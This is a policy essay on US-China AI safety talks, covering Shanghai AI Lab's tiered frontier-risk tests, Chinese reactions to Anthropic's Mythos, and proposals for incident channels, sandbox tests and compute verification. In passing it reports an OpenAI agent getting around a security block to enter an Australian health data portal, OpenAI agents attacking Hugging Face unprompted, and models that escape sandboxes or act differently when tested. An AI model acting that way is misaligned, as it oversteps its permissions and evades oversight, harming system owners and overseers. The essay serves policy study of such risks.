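Shanghai AI Lab has produced some of the most detailed Chinese evidence on frontier risks. In July 2025 it published tests of more than 20 models, with contributions from Concordia AI staff, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. The tests covered seven areas of risk: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, unsupervised AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

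For each area, the researchers defined a red line, which no model should cross, and a yellow line, which gives early warning. Developers can release a model normally if it is in the green zone, below both lines. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend its development or deployment.

No model crossed a red line. Most reached the yellow zone for manipulation, and a few reasoning models reached it for deception or self-replication. None reached it for hacking or unsupervised AI research. For most models, the researchers could not rule out that they had reached it for biological and chemical weapons.

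The yellow and red lines work much like the thresholds that Yao and the other scientists had proposed in Venice ten months earlier, so a state-backed laboratory was now using the idea to sort actual models. It is uncertain whether the laboratory got the idea from the Venice proposal, because Anthropic and other Western companies also publish thresholds and Chinese researchers read them.

Jack Clark's remark that Shanghai AI Lab's results resembled Anthropic's matters because the lab's results could persuade Chinese officials. Officials may suspect Anthropic of exaggerating a danger to hold China back, but they cannot suspect Shanghai AI Lab of that. They can summon the lab's researchers, ask what was left out, and have the test repeated on a model they choose. Officials can also quote the researchers to their superiors without seeming to take instructions from Americans. The results also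 cover models that Chinese people use. Singer and colleagues think Chinese leaders will worry more about a danger that arises in a Chinese lab than about a foreign product blocked by the country's internet controls.

But a local test can also reassure officials. An official who read the Shanghai results in 2025, nine months before Mythos, could reasonably have concluded that hacking was not yet an urgent problem. Later Chinese results were more worrying. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its own risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The next month, however, when TC260 described models escaping human control, its most dramatic example resembled an American incident. There is still no sign that a Chinese regulator has adopted a yellow line. The most likely route to adoption is through the working group on safety standards, because Zhou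 Bowen leads both that group and the lab.

The scientists seem to have changed official documents more than the regulators' daily work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the Shanghai conference at which Xi spoke, finds that Chinese authorities still concentrate on political content. It expects proposals about loss of control to make little headway, and joint work against criminals and terrorists to do better. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, says that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that its leaders take AI very seriously as an economic tool but are not preoccupied with machines that match or surpass people. Officials who think this way have less reason to fear losing control.

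### How China reacted to Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, few Chinese commentators doubted its claims about the model's abilities, and the technology press showed grudging respect, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told one outlet that if it was all true, half the people in the profession "should just jump into a river". Wen'an then admitted exaggerating and said the flaws Mythos had found could not yet empty anyone's Alipay account. The real change, Wen'an said, was that attackers would need much less skill.

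Other writers focused on Anthropic's business motives. The technology blog Cyber Zen Heart accepted that Anthropic had real safety concerns but also saw the restricted release as a way to set a higher price. A writer for Founder Park imagined Amodei charging protection money to companies that shared Anthropic's values. Neither writer made policy, but some Chinese officials also seem to have played Mythos down. Matt Sheehan heard accounts of officials who treated it as one more cyber problem.

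The consultancy IDC's analysts in China were much more alarmed, mainly about Chinese companies being left without access to Mythos. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the open-source software in which the model had found serious flaws. Organisations with access would get the fixes early, while Chinese companies would have to find the flaws themselves before an attacker did.

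That same month, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic's staff at a Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore and urged them to give China access to the model. The staff refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that the exchange took place on the sidelines and that many of the formal sessions were about how each country regulates AI at home. Liberty Times' *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026) credits the story to *The New York Times*.

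American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, but China's embassy said it knew nothing about it. The news alarmed National Security Council staff, and some officials took it as a sign that Beijing would try every possible route to the model. In this case, an unofficial dialogue carried a request for a dangerous model from China to the United States. Chinese officials had a fair argument for the request, since they needed to find the flaws in their own critical infrastructure. The episode can't have helped the reputation of such meetings in Washington.

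By August, officials in Beijing privately feared that the United States would use Mythos as a weapon against China, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which relays a Bloomberg report. They resented being unable to use it even for ordinary work, and were drafting sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first. Their fear was plausible, given that former US officials said, according to the La Nación report, that Washington wanted to keep delaying China's access to the best chips so that US intelligence agencies could use the new model to get into sensitive Chinese networks.

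### Fear of AI or fear of America?

A government that feared Mythos as an American weapon would want one of its own. If it feared the technology itself, it would worry just as much about a Chinese model with the same abilities. Both fears lead to measures such as repairing software and keeping hacking tools away from criminals, but their effects differ in the cases below.

| Decision | If Beijing mainly fears America | If Beijing mainly fears AI | What has happened |
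|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model that is very good at hacking | Develop it quickly and give it to state bodies first | Test it and hold it back until safeguards work | No visible state checks on Kimi K3; Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights, apparently on its own |
| Mythos itself | Ask for access, or build an equivalent | Ask for the test results and apply the tests to Chinese models | A think tank asked for access, and the security minister called for self-reliance |
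| Transfers of dangerous models | Stop them from leaving the country | Restrict them at home as well | The draft controls cover exports only |
| Models that labs use internally | Leave them alone | Inspect them | No binding rule so far |
| AI incidents | Demand news of American failures | Make Chinese companies report theirs too | State media proposed reporting by both countries, but Beijing has announced no rule for its own companies |

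Most of the last column fits fear of America better than fear of the models. The main exception is the third safety framework, which treats deception and escape as flaws that any model can have. The security ministry may be more worried about the Americans, and the standards committee about the models. The attack on Hugging Face could bring the two closer together, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to carry it out, and an American weapon is more worrying to a Chinese security official if its owners cannot control it.

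If Beijing fears America more than AI itself, a more frightening American model will lead it to spend more on chips and its own hacking models and to ask the US for restraint, but will do little for safety at Chinese labs. Fear of AI itself would lead to more testing in China even if the US did nothing.

### Is Mythos like the Cuban Missile Crisis?

The Geopolitechs article compares Mythos with events that shocked governments into making rules, among them the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. By the following summer, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The 2026 timeline looks similar, since Washington and Beijing went from an alarming event to a promised communication channel in about five months.

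The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis has several weaknesses. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same danger at the same time, and each could destroy the other's cities, but in April 2026 only the United States had Mythos. China's position was more like the Soviet Union's in August 1945, after the United States had used the atomic bomb. Stalin responded by speeding up work on his own bomb. Even after the Cuban crisis, Moscow built missiles throughout the 1960s until it had roughly caught up. It feared both its stronger rival and the weapon itself, but spent far more money because of its fear of the rival.

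An AI agreement would also be harder to verify. The 1963 treaty covered the nuclear tests that each country could detect from outside, and left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A frontier model's safety is much harder to check from a distance, and Beijing would probably refuse white-box inspections.

China's part in this history is the most discouraging. Mao's government refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty, denounced it as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. China was behind in nuclear weapons and had not been a party to the Cuban missile crisis.

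Chernobyl, which the article also mentions, may be a better guide. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and in September governments adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could cross borders. They moved that quickly partly because experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had written guidelines in 1985 on which events to report. The diplomats of 1963 had a similar advantage because their countries had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. In both cases a disaster or near-disaster made leaders want an agreement, and earlier work made it easier to reach one.

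### How the causes combine

The dates suggest that in China, too, scientists and dangerous models influenced different decisions. TC260 issued its second safety framework, with its longer passages on loss of control, in September 2025, seven months before Mythos was known outside Anthropic's circle. The best explanation for those passages is the influence of China's own scientists, whose foreign contacts had made their concern respectable. Mythos and the Hugging Face attack explain much more of what came later, including Washington's return to the talks. They probably contributed to the prominence Xi gave AI risk in July and to the draft export controls.

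CICIR's essay shows how quickly a shock can combine with existing scientific work. It appeared five weeks after the Mythos announcement, too soon for its authors to have done much new research on AI risk. They explained the announcement using an international report that Chinese scientists had been helping to write for more than two years. Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong published their proposals in the same week, drawing on ideas they already had.

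Neither scientists' warnings nor dangerous models have done much alone. Yao's 2024 warning about extinction did not visibly change what developers had to do. Mythos got the attention of some officials who had never taken an interest in AI safety, but they explained it in familiar terms of hostile forces and foreign technology, as Chen Yixin did in his September article. Earlier contact with foreigners could not prevent that interpretation, but it meant that Beijing also had people who could offer another one.

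Of the three causes, the unofficial dialogues are the hardest to credit with moving Beijing, because they work mostly through the scientists. Without the Brookings series or the Venice meeting, Yao and Zhou would still have read American papers and tested Chinese models, though they might have used different terms and had fewer Americans to call. Those terms and contacts are probably worth the modest cost of the meetings, but they are a much smaller effect than moving the party.

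Events can also cut off the contacts that make those events useful. In June 2026 the United States limited foreign access to Anthropic's models, partly out of concern that China might get hold of Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The more dangerous a model is, the more reason each government has to keep its experts away from the other's. Semi-official meetings have continued so far. Chinese government agencies attended the third round of a series that includes the Asia Society, held in Beijing on 25 August with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

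## Which kind of talks would have the most influence?

Chinese scientists and dangerous models seem to have influenced Beijing more than diplomats have. A well-designed official dialogue could still give those scientists better evidence and help them get more attention from officials. The main proposals differ on whether Beijing would change its decisions because of a weaker position in the AI race, an offer of chips in return, better knowledge of the dangers, a way to handle emergencies, or a limit that binds both countries.

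### Pressure first, agreement later

McGuire, who thinks fear of falling behind drives Beijing's AI policy, would combine a narrow safety dialogue with "maximum pressure". Chinese companies still get American computing power by buying chips, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them through third countries and making their own with American tools. McGuire wants Washington to close all four routes, and estimates that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. McGuire argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply with an agreement because better American models would help Washington catch it cheating.

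The plan would take a long time to work. The American lead would take ten months to grow from eight months to 18 even if Chinese labs made no progress, and 20 months if they progressed half as fast as American labs. McGuire says that AI models double in capability every four months. If that is literally true, then in the 20-month case, American models would be 32 times as capable as they were at the start by the time serious bargaining began, and Chinese models would be more than five times as capable.

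The gap has also been shrinking. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 9 percent in May. A gap in benchmark scores does not convert neatly into a lead in months, but McGuire's argument depends on the gap growing.

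His argument is weakest on verification. He says any agreement Beijing signed today would be impossible to verify, yet he expects Beijing to fear detection later. Better American models might help spies break into Chinese networks, but it is not obvious that this would reveal what a lab was training in a closed data centre.

Pressure may also convince Beijing that safety is a pretext for holding China back. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn that Chinese leaders may cut corners on safety to catch up if they see American AI as a threat to the party's rule. Brundage and Werner recommend reassuring Beijing that Washington does not mean to undermine the party's authority.

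Washington tightened its chip rules in the same week of November 2026 that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which was a small test of both views. Beijing did not walk out, which counts against the idea that pressure makes talks impossible, but it did not ask for limits either. On 1 December its Commerce Ministry called the new rules an attempt to suppress China's AI development, Global Times reported. Such pressure probably makes Beijing more afraid of America but does little to make it worry about its own models.

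### Trading chips for safety

Washington could instead loosen its chip controls if Beijing adopted safeguards. Beijing has repeatedly complained about the controls, so chips are probably what it wants most from Washington.

McGuire, Singer and Sheehan all reject trading chips for safeguards. Washington could not take back a chip once a Chinese company had it, while Beijing could quietly drop a safeguard. Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials wanted only chips. Offering chips could even delay safety measures, since a government that expects chips in return for a safeguard has a reason not to adopt it without them.

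The case for the trade is mostly indirect. Li Yan, who directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at CICIR, the state security ministry's think tank, argues in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, an article on the Hong Kong site HK01, that in healthy competition each country innovates and does not cut off the other's supply chain. Li does not offer a safety measure in return. Brundage and Werner think export controls can only postpone China's acquisition of very powerful AI, though they do not propose selling chips. If they are right about the controls, Washington's bargaining power from them shrinks every year, and it might as well use it.

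A defender could also answer the point about taking chips back by suggesting that Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad. Washington could then end the rentals if Beijing broke its word. But in November Washington moved to stop such rentals.

The chips now on offer would not gain Washington much anyway. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were fairly small (UDN, *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*). Washington would have to offer something better than the H200, and almost nobody in American politics wants to do that.

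### Technical exchange without bargaining

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" relies on each government to adopt safeguards for its own reasons, while talks help both do it well. In MacCarthy and Schonander's stricter version of this idea, neither side would adopt a test, safeguard or limit only because the other had agreed to do so. Specialists from the two governments would meet often, compare how they test models and what they do about the results, and perhaps contact each other between meetings if something urgent came up.

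The most influential talks would start with three dangers: hacking, the making of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out chips and Chinese access to American models. The two sides could work on making open-weight models safer, which nobody yet knows how to do, but the Americans should not press China to give up these models, because Beijing would see that as a way to hold back its companies.

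This kind of exchange could affect Beijing's decisions by changing its estimate of how likely a disaster is, or by making a test cheaper to run. Sheehan suggested two subjects at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily. One was how to check for loss of control when a model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The other was how to build a sandbox, or closed test environment, that a model cannot escape. China's third safety framework had described both problems a month earlier, so Chinese engineers would not need to be persuaded that these problems exist.

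Sheehan also wants the Americans to learn from China, which has four years' experience registering and testing AI services and having companies, academics and officials write standards together. This could also give the talks more influence, because Chinese officials who had taught the Americans something would find it easier to defend an American idea at home.

But an exchange may never lead to restraint that requires sacrifice. It works best for safeguards that would benefit China whatever the United States did. Others would be worthwhile for China only if the United States made its own adoption conditional on China's, as in the illustrative calculation. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out that kind of offer, and Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

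Talks can also become a substitute for action. Kimmel points out that either government may want to look responsible, or to add a line to a summit statement, without changing anything. As a safeguard, each side could be expected to bring new test results to every session. A delegation that repeatedly brought none would probably be attending only for appearances.

### What Chinese experts want

Chinese specialists have proposed their own designs for talks, and the most modest resemble the American ones. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic, according to Concordia AI. She suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or separate exercises on AI accidents, a dialogue on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. In September, Xiao wrote that talks cannot end the strategic competition but could keep it from causing a crisis.

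Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. He wants Britain, France and Russia to join it, and the United States and China to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree which uses to rule out. They might, for example, allow AI to sort satellite images but not to recommend a launch.

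Cai Cuihong of Fudan insists on reciprocity. She wants both sides to exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and techniques for detecting deepfakes, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" review or compliance systems that Washington defined alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. A shared test could meet her condition if Chinese experts helped design it and American companies took it too.

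The most ambitious Chinese idea comes from Liu Chong, who directs a research centre on technology and strategy at CICIR and published it just after the Washington summit. Liu wants the two countries to agree on a common language for AI risk before they try to write comprehensive rules. They would settle how much independent action by a model counts as dangerous, which behaviours count as a security incident, and when a growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (최, for the Korean news agency Newspim) describes the idea and cites the *South China Morning Post*.

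Liu thinks AI changes too fast for fixed red lines, so he proposes responses that become stricter as the danger grows. For example, the two sides might agree that a lab should run more tests if its model escaped a standard sandbox once in a thousand attempts, postpone release if it escaped once in a hundred, and stop training if it escaped once in ten. (These numbers are invented.) Neither country would have to share its core technology or model parameters, or adopt the other's industrial policy.

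This would connect evidence to restraint, which a purely technical exchange does not do. Strikingly, the idea comes from a think tank under the state security ministry, though Liu does not speak for the ministry. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed. That is less even-handed than Cai's reciprocity, and American negotiators would surely ask Chinese labs to disclose as much.

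The two countries have some practice at agreeing on terms. By June 2026, Tsinghua's security centre and Brookings had each published three reports on AI terminology. But officials would bargain harder than scholars over what counts as a dangerous level of autonomy, because their definition might one day stop a Chinese company's training run.

### Red lines and an incident channel

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, has proposed a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments would draw red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report the proposal, think it is too much to expect at the next stage. Agreement on model theft looks especially hard, because each government has accused the other side of wrongdoing over it and neither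 wants to give up spying.

The two governments have promised an incident channel, which is a more modest version of the same idea. Whether anyone uses it will depend on its design.

An incident in Australia shows how the choice of threshold could affect which incidents are covered. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data met a security block, got around it and entered a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It obtained internal files and tried to write to the server, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have covered the intrusion, but Kyle Chan's, which requires serious harm, might not have.

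He Lifeng and Bessent discussed a mechanism in New York that would use a third threshold, major incidents that affect national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. Officials would have to make a political judgement before they could send a warning. A simpler threshold would be a list of events that an engineer can recognise, such as a model leaving its test environment and entering someone else's computer.

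Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, VOA reported. The affected government may not be able to tell them apart, and the other side can say "it was an accident" whether or not that is true. A useful warning would therefore include details the receiver can check, such as the time of the intrusion and the addresses of the machines involved, but it could leave out how the model works. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. Chan would begin with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents already public, and work out detailed disclosure rules later.

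Even a well-designed channel fails if one side doesn't answer. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line meant for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said that by shooting the balloon down, the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks. Kimmel fears that Beijing might also leave an AI hotline unanswered in a politically sensitive incident.

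The call in 2023 went unanswered because taking it would have been a political gesture for the Chinese military, not because the equipment failed. An AI channel would be less exposed to this problem if technical staff ran it and had standing permission to receive a warning without asking their leaders. Triolo suggests putting such staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Sisson adds that leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command or similar infrastructure, so the staff would also need a direct route to them.

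Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in August 1963. Though called the "red telephone," it was an encrypted telegraph link, as CCTV News notes. Written messages left a record and gave each side time to translate and think. Operators also sent test messages every hour, so answering was routine. Regular drills on the AI channel would make answering routine there too, and would show before a crisis whether Beijing replied.

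In early October Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told the state broadcaster that he understood the channel had started operating. Neither government has confirmed this. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing a channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

A channel does little to prevent accidents, but it could influence Beijing if Chinese companies had to report escapes to their own government first. Officials would then get a steady supply of evidence about Chinese models, which they could not dismiss as American propaganda.

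### A binding limit on development

The most ambitious proposals would have both countries limit or pause the development of frontier AI. Kimmel describes one, Plan A, in which they would declare their computing power and agree to pause AI training by 2029. MIRI wants an international halt. In principle, a mutual limit would address Beijing's reason for refusing restraint that requires sacrifice, because China would not fall behind the United States by holding back.

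The influence of talks depends on each side being able to check the other. Brundage and Werner expect verification to rely on tracking the use of computing power. This might work because training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that a country would find it hard to hide. China's draft export controls treat a model as frontier AI if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. An H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. Training such a model in 90 days would therefore take about 32,000 of these chips, in a building that uses tens of megawatts.

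But counting chips does not show how they are used. A lab could disguise a training run as ordinary service to customers or divide it among smaller sites. It could also learn to train an equally dangerous model with less computation, as DeepSeek has done before, so the limit would have to keep falling. Inspectors would probably have to look inside the data centres eventually.

Chinese experts suspect that inspections would be a cover for spying, and some Americans have given them reason to. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that without talks the United States would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", according to Chow. Chu was defending dialogue to an American audience, but a Chinese security official could quote her as a reason to keep inspectors out.

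Brundage and Werner point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, to compare ways of checking how powerful a test had been. They could do this without seeing how the other side's warhead worked. In an AI version, the United States and China might attach meters to a few older chips in a data centre in each country and let both sides try to cheat. If the meters worked, the experiment would make a later limit more believable without committing either country to it.

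A limit has little political support in either capital. James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. After Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said he did not want to "integrate" the two countries' AI programmes, Lianhe Zaobao reported.

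Even so, Chinese scientists can argue for restraint in the official press. In February 2026, a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi about an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts from the interview under a headline ending "Better slow than sorry", and noted that the views were not necessarily those of China Daily.

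### Kimmel's survey of negotiators

Kimmel, the former US diplomat, asked 13 people which topics an official dialogue should cover. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety in unofficial dialogues. Each rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

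Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much more doubtful that it would happen. They scored only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the two countries already had a statement, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The people from unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

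Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

The sample is too small to reliably rank topics with similar scores. Changing one of the seven officials' ratings from 2 to 4 would raise the group's average by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel also chose the respondents from professional connections, plus referrals for the second group, so they may share Kimmel's outlook. All the officials had served on the American side, but feasibility depends heavily on what Beijing would accept.

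The survey's more informative finding is that people who had negotiated with Beijing were more pessimistic than people who had discussed AI with Chinese experts. Each group's experience could have misled it. The officials remember many failed talks, most of them on other subjects, while participants in unofficial dialogues meet the Chinese experts most interested in safety. It is therefore encouraging that misuse by non-state actors did well overall, especially since Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao have also called it a shared danger.

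### Who should be in the room?

After the mismatch in Geneva, trade and finance officials led both sides in New York. He Lifeng and Bessent are still useful because Chinese officials need what Chan calls a "green light from the top" before they can speak freely. They could open the talks, then leave the details to a technical working group, which should meet separately from the trade negotiators. Kimmel would keep chip controls in the existing economic channels.

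On the Chinese side, the group needs people who can turn a test into a requirement. Zhou Bowen is an obvious choice because he links Shanghai AI Lab to the drafting of standards. The internet regulator should also attend, because companies already file their models with it. China's computer emergency response centre could staff the incident channel. The natural American counterpart is the government's model-testing centre. Washington would have to make clear that its trade blacklist does not stop Americans from discussing safety with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Beijing would have to let its best engineers travel or join online.

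Companies know the most about their own models, but Chinese officials will discount a warning from Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies' engineers should therefore answer questions and leave the recommendations to others. Kimmel suggests that Washington also ask the public for comments, as it did for its new trade board with China. It could ask which safety measures would work less well if the other country's government didn't take part.

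The armed forces need their own group. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The two militaries could begin with one that nearly happened. According to CCTV News, CNN reported in September that an American analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that US forces were preparing to board the ship before an officer checked the report. If the ship had been Chinese, each side would have had to decide whom to call and what to believe.

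### Where to start

The table ranks the possible topics by how likely they seem to influence Beijing, starting with those that would require it to give up the least.

| Topic | How it could change Beijing's decisions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Chinese labs repeat tests on Chinese models and find the danger at home | A detailed test can teach an attacker |
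| Terms and thresholds for AI incidents | Chinese companies have to report escapes to their own government | Beijing may not answer in a crisis |
| Sandboxes, and models that recognise tests | Regulators get a test they can write into the planned standard on agents | Engineers may reveal how they train models |
| AI in nuclear command | The 2024 statement gains procedures that officers must follow | The Chinese military has to take part |
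| Liu Chong's response levels | Beijing agrees in advance when a lab should slow or stop | The two sides must agree who decides that a model has reached a level |
| A limit on development | China can hold back without falling behind | Verification and fear of spying |

The first three topics suit an exchange without bargaining, but response levels and a limit would require bargaining because Beijing would accept them only if American companies faced the same rule. Negotiators could test that kind of deal on something small, such as each government promising to make its companies report sandbox escapes within three days if the other did the same. Beijing would give up little, and both sides would find out whether a conditional promise between them lasts.
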